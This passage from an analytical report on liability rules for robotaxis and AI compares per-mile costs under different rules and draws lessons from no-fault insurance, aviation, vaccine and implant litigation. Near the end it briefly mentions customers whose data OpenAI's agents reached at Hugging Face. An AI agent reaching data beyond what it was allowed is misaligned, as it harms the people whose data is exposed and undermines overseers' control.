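| Robotaxi pays in full | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Robotaxi inherits the 30% rate | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Negligence, and the company takes reasonable care | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Robotaxi pays in full, plus a $200 million punitive award every ten years | 18.0 | 6.0 | −12.0 | 1.0, plus any fall in the risk of another award |
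| Both pay in full | 8.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The negligence row shows an ideal case; a real company would sometimes lose in court, as in the left-turn crash, so its bill would be above zero. Negligence gives companies a strong incentive to meet the legal standard but little incentive to exceed it. A government safety threshold has the same weakness. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that if regulators only required cars to beat the average driver, manufacturers might make the cars "only as safe as required".

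Punitive damages can correct for the fact that some victims never collect. If a company pays only one in three of the people it carelessly injures, tripling the damages makes it bear the full cost of those injuries. But an award the size of the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, even once in ten years, would cost the fleet ten cents a mile, more than all the harm the cars cause. The company will behave well if that lets it avoid such awards. But if juries award them unpredictably, they act like a tax on every mile, and the company will deploy fewer cars without making them safer.

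Only the rule in the last row gives the company a 12-cent advantage, which equals the harm society avoids when a robotaxi replaces a human driver. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) removed one legal obstacle to that rule in theory by arguing that common activities such as driving should not be exempt from strict liability. The political obstacle is bigger because, on these figures, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay $1,680 more.

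Inherited leniency also gives the company too little reward for replacing human drivers, 3.6 cents instead of 12 (second row). But some robotaxi miles don't replace human driving, because the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken the train, or because the car is driving empty to its next pickup. Each of those miles adds eight cents of harm and prevents none, so a company that pays only 2.4 cents will drive too many of them.

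A government could make robotaxi companies pay in full for the harm they cause and separately subsidise the miles that replace human driving. The right subsidy here would be 14 cents a mile, which is the harm per mile that human drivers cause but don't pay for. Companies would then have a full incentive both to prevent injuries and to replace human drivers. The main difficulty would be working out which miles qualify.

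These differences matter less for taxis than the table suggests. A taxi ride costs several dollars a mile, most of it for the driver, so two cents a mile will not determine whether a company replaces its drivers with software. They matter more to car owners. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, the gap between the first two rows is $672 a year, enough to influence which car to buy.

### Do human drivers pay about 30%?

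The 30% figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for crowded places. The best-known evidence is about insurance costs. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2005) starts with two cars that collide because one ran a red light. Only one driver was negligent, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway. So each car on the road adds to other people's crash costs even when its driver does nothing wrong, and no injury rule charges the driver for that added cost.

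To measure this, they compared insurance costs within each American state from 1987 to 1995 as its traffic grew denser. In California, adding one typical driver raised other people's insurance costs by between $1,725 and $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The average California driver paid $744 in premiums for collision and liability cover in 1996. Drivers therefore paid between 19% and 30% of the insured cost of their driving, counting both their own premiums and the cost to others.

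The estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of nearly half the lower figure, and they come from old data. They also vary greatly by place. In North Dakota an extra driver cost others about $10 a year, and the true figure could easily be zero, so drivers there already paid nearly all of the insured cost. Robotaxis mostly operate in dense cities, so the Californian figure is a better guide for them.

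Edlin and Karaca-Mandic measured what an extra car adds to the cost of everyone's crashes, including those in which its driver was blameless, so their estimate isn't quite the quantity in the example. A robotaxi adds to traffic too, so even a company that pays for every injury its cars cause may leave some of this cost to others.

A second approach compares what insurers pay with the total cost of crashes. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic cite about $100 billion a year in insured costs and more than $350 billion in total costs, so insurance covers at most 29%. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* puts insurance at six cents a mile and the full social cost at 29 cents, or 21%. Both totals include drivers' own injuries, which aren't a sign of leniency because drivers bear that harm themselves. So drivers probably pay for a somewhat larger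 share of the harm they do to others.

The example's 20 cents of harm per mile is also within the range of official estimates. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* puts the total at nearly $1.4 trillion when it includes lost quality of life. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so crashes cost roughly 10 cents a mile without lost quality of life and 42 cents with it.

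The share of crash costs that human drivers pay matters more than the total. If they pay 50%, the robotaxi in the example has the smaller bill, eight cents against their ten. If they pay 20%, a robotaxi that pays in full has to cut harm by more than 80% to have the smaller bill. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be just enough, if the cost of its crashes fell as much as their number.

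### The cost of waiting

Marchant and Bazzi describe carmakers' worries about liability as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. If a rule delays cars that are safer than human drivers, more people die in crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, estimates how many by comparing a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

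RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer than people | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Safety reaches about 90% better than people | 2035 | Before going on sale |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

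In this comparison, waiting results in 520,000 more deaths, or about 26,000 for each year of delay. In the long run, waiting does not save more lives under any of the conditions tested. At best, the two policies save about the same number, which requires the cars to improve quickly without being widely used. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible because the software learns mainly from driving on real roads.

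The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that the user supplies the pace of adoption, the improvement in safety and the growth in traffic, and the model predicts none of them. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles.) Waymo has since reached its 82% reduction after 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. So large improvements before wide use now look much more plausible than they did in 2017, at least on city streets.

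The strongest objection to early deployment is that a scandal could set the technology back. Kalra made this point herself, saying that a backlash over one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and that the right safety threshold was probably between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. Suppose early release might cause a backlash so severe that nobody ever adopted the cars, and waiting carried no such risk. By a rough estimate from RAND's two scenarios, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of that backlash was above 47%.

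The backlashes so far have been much milder than that. Uber and Cruise eventually left the business after their crashes, but Waymo kept expanding. The public and regulators seem to punish the company involved more than the technology.

Besides, a company that must pay for the harm it does can still deploy as soon as it thinks its cars are safe enough to be profitable. Any lives lost to delay would result from the company paying more for harm than a human driver does. In the example, the difference is two cents a mile, which would be unlikely to delay a taxi service by 20 years.

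### Models with more moving parts

In the cents-per-mile example, the robotaxi's safety is fixed at launch. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a company that improves its product's safety over time and chooses when to launch and what to charge, with the model calibrated to the American car market. In the model, stricter liability made cars safer in the long run but slowed adoption and reduced early spending on safety, probably because a company that expects to sell fewer cars has fewer sales from which to recover that spending. Negligence-based liability encouraged early investment without harming safety later.

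That result favours a negligence rule during a launch, but the model includes only one company. A company with rivals might lose customers to a safer competitor if it held back on early safety. A robotaxi operator's incentives may also differ from those of a company that sells cars, because it earns money from each ride and can update its cars after launch.

In the paper that proposed making companies pay damages to the state, Shavell concluded that once all cars are automated, strict liability gives customers no extra reason to want safer ones. If two automated cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, each manufacturer pays the other car's owner $25,000 and recovers the money by charging its own customers a fee per mile. Each owner is compensated for the loss but pays $25,000 per accident in fees, and so ends up no better or worse off than without any liability.

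The result holds for crashes between similar cars with different makers. If one company runs both cars and must compensate everyone in them, it bears the whole $50,000, so a city served by a single robotaxi fleet would not have this problem. Pedestrians have no manufacturer to pay the other side's losses, so strict liability still gives companies a reason to avoid hitting them.

Human drivers may also change how they drive around the new cars. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models a lawmaker, a manufacturer and road users as players in a game. One problem it considers is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences. A driver who expects every robotaxi to brake for her might cut in front of them more often. If the company has to pay for the resulting crashes regardless of fault, she has even less reason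 to be careful.

One company often develops the model behind a chatbot or AI agent and another deploys it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider of a language model selling to several competing deployers. Competition generally leads the deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider can spend too little, because much of the benefit of a safer model goes to others. If so, making only deployers liable would put pressure on the companies that already have more reason to invest. Deployers can add filters to a chatbot but usually can't retrain the underlying model.

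### What the bill leaves out

**Reputation** can make a company careful even if the law does not. Shavell illustrated this with food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dangerous ones, so owners take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene gains nothing, because customers can't tell it is safer. Robotaxi passengers have similar trouble comparing companies, since Waymo publishes its mileage but its competitors release little. Pedestrians can't choose which company's cars drive past them, so reputation protects them only if passengers care about people outside the car.

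**Regulators** can cost a company more than its victims' claims do. If the fleet in the example earns $2 a mile, a two-week suspension costs it about $15 million in revenue, nearly as much as the $16 million of harm its cars do in a year. A company that fears losing its permit will fix problems that its expected liability would not justify fixing. But it will concentrate on the failures that regulators notice, such as a car blocking a fire engine, and may neglect small injuries.

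Insurers hardly charge motorists by the mile. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic found that State Farm, the largest American car insurer, gave most customers only a 15% discount for predicting that they would drive less than 7,500 miles a year, though those who drove less than that averaged 3,600 miles and the others 13,000. Once a motorist has paid her premium, another trip adds almost nothing to her insurance bill, so the six-cent average in the example barely affects whether she drives. A robotaxi company that pays for its own crashes would consider the crash cost of every mile. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic suggested requiring insurers to charge by the mile, which would discourage unnecessary trips without raising the average driver's bill.

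Insurers can also press a company to be safer by charging it more or refusing to cover it, but they do this to reduce their own payouts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns insurance for developers of advanced AI, points out that the extent of a company's liability therefore limits what insurers can achieve. If a company has to pay for only 30% of the harm it causes, its insurer also has to pay for only that 30%.

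**Small companies** may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-20 chance each year of releasing a bad update that does $100 million of harm, and can pay at most $5 million, the amount California requires. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the start-up's expected liability is only $250,000, so it would not buy a $1 million testing programme that removed the risk. A large company that could pay the full $100 million would. Strict liability does not help, because the start-up still can't pay more than it has. A higher insurance requirement would help, since an insurer covering the whole $100 million would insist on the tests or charge at least $5 million a year, but the requirement would also keep some careful start-ups out of the market.

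### Keeping a human in the seat

A company can also reduce its liability costs by selling a system that a human must supervise. Suppose a supervised system causes 16 cents of harm a mile, twice as much as the driverless one, and its maker pays a third of that, the share the jury assigned to Tesla in *Benavides*. The maker would pay 5.3 cents a mile, against eight cents for a driverless car whose operator pays in full, so the more dangerous product would cost its company less. In practice the maker would usually pay even less than 5.3 cents, because most victims claim only against the driver.

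*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they only partly controlled. Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to monitoring the plane had to fly it. They reacted wrongly, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes later. News reports concentrated on their mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

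The pilots did make a fatal error, and so did the Uber operator who was watching television. Elish argues that engineers knew people were bad at suddenly taking over from a machine and still gave them that job. Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, but in the Uber case prosecutors charged the operator and not the company.

People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly. The press blamed the software, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing anything had gone wrong. That excuse is weaker for someone who was supposed to be watching the road.

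Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, abandoned cars that would hand control back to a person in difficult moments because its designers did not think they could make the handover safe. This choice made the company easier to sue but probably made its cars safer. Lawmakers who want other companies to do the same could remove the financial advantage of relying on a human supervisor by making the maker of a defective system liable for all of the victim's damages, as the European Union's new directive does.

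Companies can use the same arrangement with AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to blame, while the designer of the memory or search component that caused the error is not. Adding an approval button costs almost nothing. If courts treat the click as the decision, the button reduces the company's expected liability even when the person clicking has no realistic way to spot the error.

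## What happened when liability was loosened or tightened before?

In theory, people who must pay for more of the harm they cause should take more care, or do less of whatever causes it. Economists have tested this by studying times when a change in the law, or a wave of lawsuits, shifted who paid for accidents. The most useful cases concern car insurance, small aircraft, vaccines and medical implants.

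### No-fault car insurance

Between 1971 and 1976, 16 American states adopted no-fault car insurance. Under these laws, an injured driver's own insurer pays the medical bills, whoever caused the crash, but the injured person cannot sue the other driver unless the injury passes a threshold, such as a certain amount of medical spending. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that even modest thresholds halved the number of people who successfully claimed from another driver, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. Careless drivers therefore paid less for hurting others, which in theory would make them more careless.

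Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested this prediction with data on traffic deaths in every state from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, they compared no-fault states with states that had only made insurance compulsory, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found about 6% more deaths under no-fault, and more deaths where the thresholds were higher. If the whole country had adopted no-fault, a 6% increase would have meant at least 2,400 extra deaths a year.

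Studies disagree about whether no-fault car insurance increases traffic deaths. Loughran's 2001 RAND study, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, covered 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states that adopted it, and no link with driver negligence. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found fatality rates 5.5% to 9.9% higher under no-fault, according to Wharton business school's research magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. Cohen and Dehejia also describe a 1982 study that found more deaths under no-fault and a 1986 study that repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Cohen and Dehejia's own estimate shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when they look only at the years close to each change in the law.

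Another reason to doubt the larger estimates is that the thresholds mostly stop suits over minor injuries. Families can still sue over a death, so no-fault could raise deaths only by making drivers less careful in general. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate that deaths rise by 2% for each percentage point of motorists who become insured is also hard to believe. Among 100 equally dangerous motorists, each accounts for 1% of deaths. If one of them buys insurance and total deaths rise by 2%, that motorist must have become three times as dangerous. Uninsured drivers may be riskier than average, as Cohen and Dehejia point out, but even one who was already three times as dangerous as the average would have to become two-thirds more dangerous.

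Still, a small increase in deaths seems more likely than none. Cohen and Dehejia cite studies from Quebec, Australia and New Zealand that also found more deaths under no-fault. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of insurance. If that is right, the minimum that California doubled in 2025 will give families better compensation but may also lead to some additional deaths.

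These studies probably understate how a company would react to a change in liability. Motorists already have their own safety as a reason to drive carefully, and their insurers pay most claims. A robotaxi company pays for its crashes directly or through premiums that reflect its record, and it employs people who can calculate whether a repair would save more than it costs.

No-fault auto insurance lost favour mainly because it became expensive. RAND researchers found that medical costs had grown sharply under it but said they needed more research to explain exactly why, according to Insurance Journal (2010). A fund that paid everyone hurt by an automated vehicle, as Abraham and Rabin proposed, could have the same problem.

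### Small aircraft

American manufacturers' shipments of small private planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. Injured people could then sue over any plane a company had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* barred most suits against the manufacturer once a plane was more than 18 years old. It covered planes with fewer than 20 seats that were not used for scheduled passenger service.

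In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Helland and Tabarrok used the Act to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue. A change in liability usually affects makers and customers at once, so the two effects can't be separated. Here the makers had designed the planes decades earlier and could do little to change them, so any change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

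Losing the right to sue reduced a small plane's chance of an accident by 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a 2013 Marginal Revolution post by Tabarrok. About 0.7% of small planes had an accident in an average year between 1982 and 2003, so this is about one accident fewer each year for every 1,000 planes. The study compared planes on either side of the 18-year age limit for lawsuits, before and after 1994, while allowing for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture.

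In their 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok checked the result by pretending that the Act had passed in 1987, and found no fall in accidents. They also compared planes aged 17 with planes aged 19 and found a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Owners retired old planes sooner and seem to have flown much less at night. Accident records list precautions such as seat belts and inspections, but planes that crash are not a fair sample of all planes. The researchers therefore looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on the weather alone, since that kind of bad luck can strike careful and careless pilots alike. Among these planes, the ones that had lost liability cover were more likely to have been inspected recently, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn a seat belt.

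The weakest part of the study is the breakdown by type of accident. In the draft, only minor accidents fell, and by nearly 100%, which the draft itself describes as too large a drop. In the published version, both minor and major accidents fell when no mechanical failure was involved. The overall reduction was similar in both versions, so the main finding is more reliable than the breakdown.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, calculated that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, cutting sales of new planes by 90%. People kept flying old planes instead, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35%. Nelson and Drews probably attribute too much of the fall in sales to liability, since experts the GAO consulted also pointed to two recessions, high costs and declining interest in flying. After the Act, shipments tripled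 to 2,816 in 2000, but the strong economy helped, and the price of a typical propeller plane still rose by a quarter after inflation.

Nelson and Drews's result supports Abbott's worry that liability can keep people using a more dangerous machine, such as a car with a human driver.

The fall in accidents that Helland and Tabarrok found is much less relevant. It happened because the people who lost the right to sue could also prevent the accidents. Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of accidents in this kind of flying, and a pilot can have the plane inspected, stay on the ground at night or sell it. A robotaxi's passenger can do little more than fasten a seat belt, and a pedestrian cannot inspect the taxi's software. Pedestrians already have every reason to avoid being hit, so losing the right to compensation would make them hardly any more careful.

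The study also provides no evidence about bystanders, because the Act still lets anyone who was not aboard the plane sue, however old the plane is. A company also cannot claim the Act's protection if it knowingly misled the aviation regulator about a relevant danger.

The makers of those old planes had also finished their design work, whereas the developer of a driving system keeps changing it. If lawmakers had given the same protection to planes still being designed, the makers might have spent less on safety, and the study could not have detected it. The Act reflects this difference, because the 18 years start again for each new part fitted to a plane. Under the same rule, a developer that replaced its software every few weeks would almost never be protected.

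Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising too far from aviation, which is heavily regulated and where pilots have a great deal of safety information. Consumers elsewhere might not respond in the same way. The closest match in AI is probably driver assistance. A driver who knew that he could not sue Tesla for his own injuries might leave a dropped phone on the floor, but when George McGee reached for his, the person killed was someone else.

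### Vaccines

In the 1980s American parents increasingly sued the makers of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, saying it had caused seizures and brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, families filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there were shortages. The price rose from well under a dollar a dose at the start of the decade to more than $11 in 1986.

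The vaccine had probably not caused much of this harm. In 2006 researchers tested 14 people whose brain damage had been blamed on the whooping cough vaccine and found that 11 had mutations linked to a severe genetic epilepsy. The companies could not have avoided those suits by making a better product, because the cases depended on what a jury would believe about the cause.

In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Families must first take their claim to a special federal court. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after the injection, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family has to prove the cause. The scheme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death. It normally pays the family's lawyers too, even if the claim fails. A family that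 rejects the result can still sue the maker, but since *Bruesewitz* it cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective.

Vaccine supply steadied under the scheme. Lederle kept selling the vaccine, suits over DTP fell to a handful a year by the late 1990s, and companies developed new vaccines, including a safer one against whooping cough that replaced the old one in the United States. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. The scheme did not bring back a market with many manufacturers. Around 2001, after some makers had left and others had production problems, vaccines were in short supply for eight of the 11 diseases against which American children were then routinely vaccinated.

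Claimants complain of delays. Congress intended a decision within 240 days, but the GAO reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken years. Claimants also complain that the $250,000 limits have not changed since 1986, when keeping up with prices would have roughly tripled them, and that the government's lawyers contest many claims although the scheme's fund has built up billions of dollars. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, objected that without suits over vaccine design, nobody would make manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advanced.

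The scheme's funding, a tax on each vaccine dose, supports Sotomayor's concern. At first the rate depended on the vaccine, at $4.56 for DTP and 29 cents for polio. Since 1997 it has been 75 cents for every disease a dose protects against, so a company does not pay less if its vaccine injures fewer children.

A robotaxi scheme could repeat this mistake. In the earlier example of a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, a $1 million repair prevented $2 million of harm annually. The repair would save the fleet nothing if every company paid the same levy per mile, but nearly the whole $2 million if each company's levy was based on its own claims.

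Vaccines, like driverless cars, are much safer on average than the alternative but still injure some people. But the Food and Drug Administration reviews every vaccine before it goes on sale, which gives makers a reason to be careful even without lawsuits, and no American agency examines driving software as closely. An official table of injuries would work well for car crashes, where the cause of a broken wrist is rarely in doubt, but badly for chatbots, because suicide has many causes and no one could use a table to tell which deaths to blame on a conversation.

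### Research and new products

Supporters of Tesla's appeal in *Benavides* argue that heavy damages discourage companies from adding safety features. The best-known evidence on liability and research supports them only in part. In a 1993 paper, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Where liability costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs spent more of their revenue on research and introduced more new products. Where costs were very high, the relationship reversed. At the average level, liability raised research spending by about 15%. The effect was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims about design.

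This is a comparison between companies, so it is weaker evidence than a change in the law. A company with complicated new products may do a lot of research and face a lot of lawsuits because of those products. The comparison also doesn't show which side of the peak an AI company would be on. The fleet in the earlier example earned $2 and did eight cents of harm per mile, so paying in full would cost it 4% of revenue. For most manufacturers, liability costs well under 1%. A robotaxi company might therefore already be in the range where more liability means less research, and a punitive award like the one in Miami would push it further into that range.

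Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, studied a sudden increase in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials. Around 1990 a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of it, and DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. Suits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers, and DuPont and others stopped selling their materials to makers of permanent implants.

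Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after this happened. New implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while patents for the materials themselves did not fall significantly. The suppliers had many other customers and could stop supplying implant makers at little cost, so the harm fell on the companies that depended on them. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most of these suits.

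A patent count is an imperfect measure because it includes ideas that would have failed or hurt people, as the jaw implants did. But the result matters for AI because most companies that deploy AI buy the underlying model from someone else. If the developer of a general model earns a few thousand dollars a year from a firm that makes epilepsy software, and could face the whole claim when a patient dies, the developer may forbid medical uses in its contract. Its own research would continue, but the makers of medical software would have to find another supplier, and some would give up.

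The threat is smaller if the developer can reduce the danger. DuPont's Teflon was not defective, and the company had no control over how the implant worked. A model that gives dangerous medical advice is partly the developer's doing, and Tsoy's model of the market suggests that developers already spend too little on safety. Exempting developers altogether, as the 1998 law nearly did for suppliers, would remove one of their reasons to fix the model.

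### Who could prevent the harm

| Change | Who could take more care | Could victims protect themselves? | What the payers faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault car insurance | Drivers | Partly, if they were drivers too | Small payments, mostly through insurers |
| 1994 aviation Act | Owners and pilots, because the old designs were finished | Mostly, if they were flying the plane | Decades of possible suits before, almost none after |
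| 1986 vaccine scheme | Manufacturers | Hardly at all | Possible claims of 200 times sales before, a fixed tax after |
| Implant suits | Implant makers far more than their suppliers | No | For suppliers, huge legal bills on tiny sales |

Reducing a company's liability made people safer in only one of these cases, where the customers were flying the aircraft and could prevent accidents by flying more carefully. Strangers injured by AI usually have no such control. The man in the crosswalk, the mother killed by a son who used ChatGPT and the customers whose data OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face could not have prevented the harm by being more careful. Reducing liability would leave them with less compensation and the company with less incentive to prevent harm, with no benefit except perhaps more deployment.

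The effect on professional users is harder to predict. A doctor can sometimes catch a mistake in the software, so a law that protected the developer might make doctors check its advice more carefully, as the aviation Act did with pilots. But pilots were risking their own planes and lives, whereas a doctor's mistake injures the patient. And, as Selbst argued, doctors often cannot spot the software's mistakes.

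Very large, unpredictable payments drove companies away from vaccines and implants. Lederle could not budget for a liability of 200 times its sales, and DuPont could not avoid its legal bills by making better Teflon. Neither case shows that a company would leave a market because it had to pay for injuries at a steady rate. German car insurers must pay without proof of fault, and Germans still drive.

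The rule most likely to discourage AI companies without making them safer is therefore one under which most victims collect nothing and a few win enormous awards. American product liability comes close to this when small claims cost too much to bring and a rare case ends in a nine-figure award. A rule that paid every victim a predictable amount could cost a company more each year and still be easier for it to manage.
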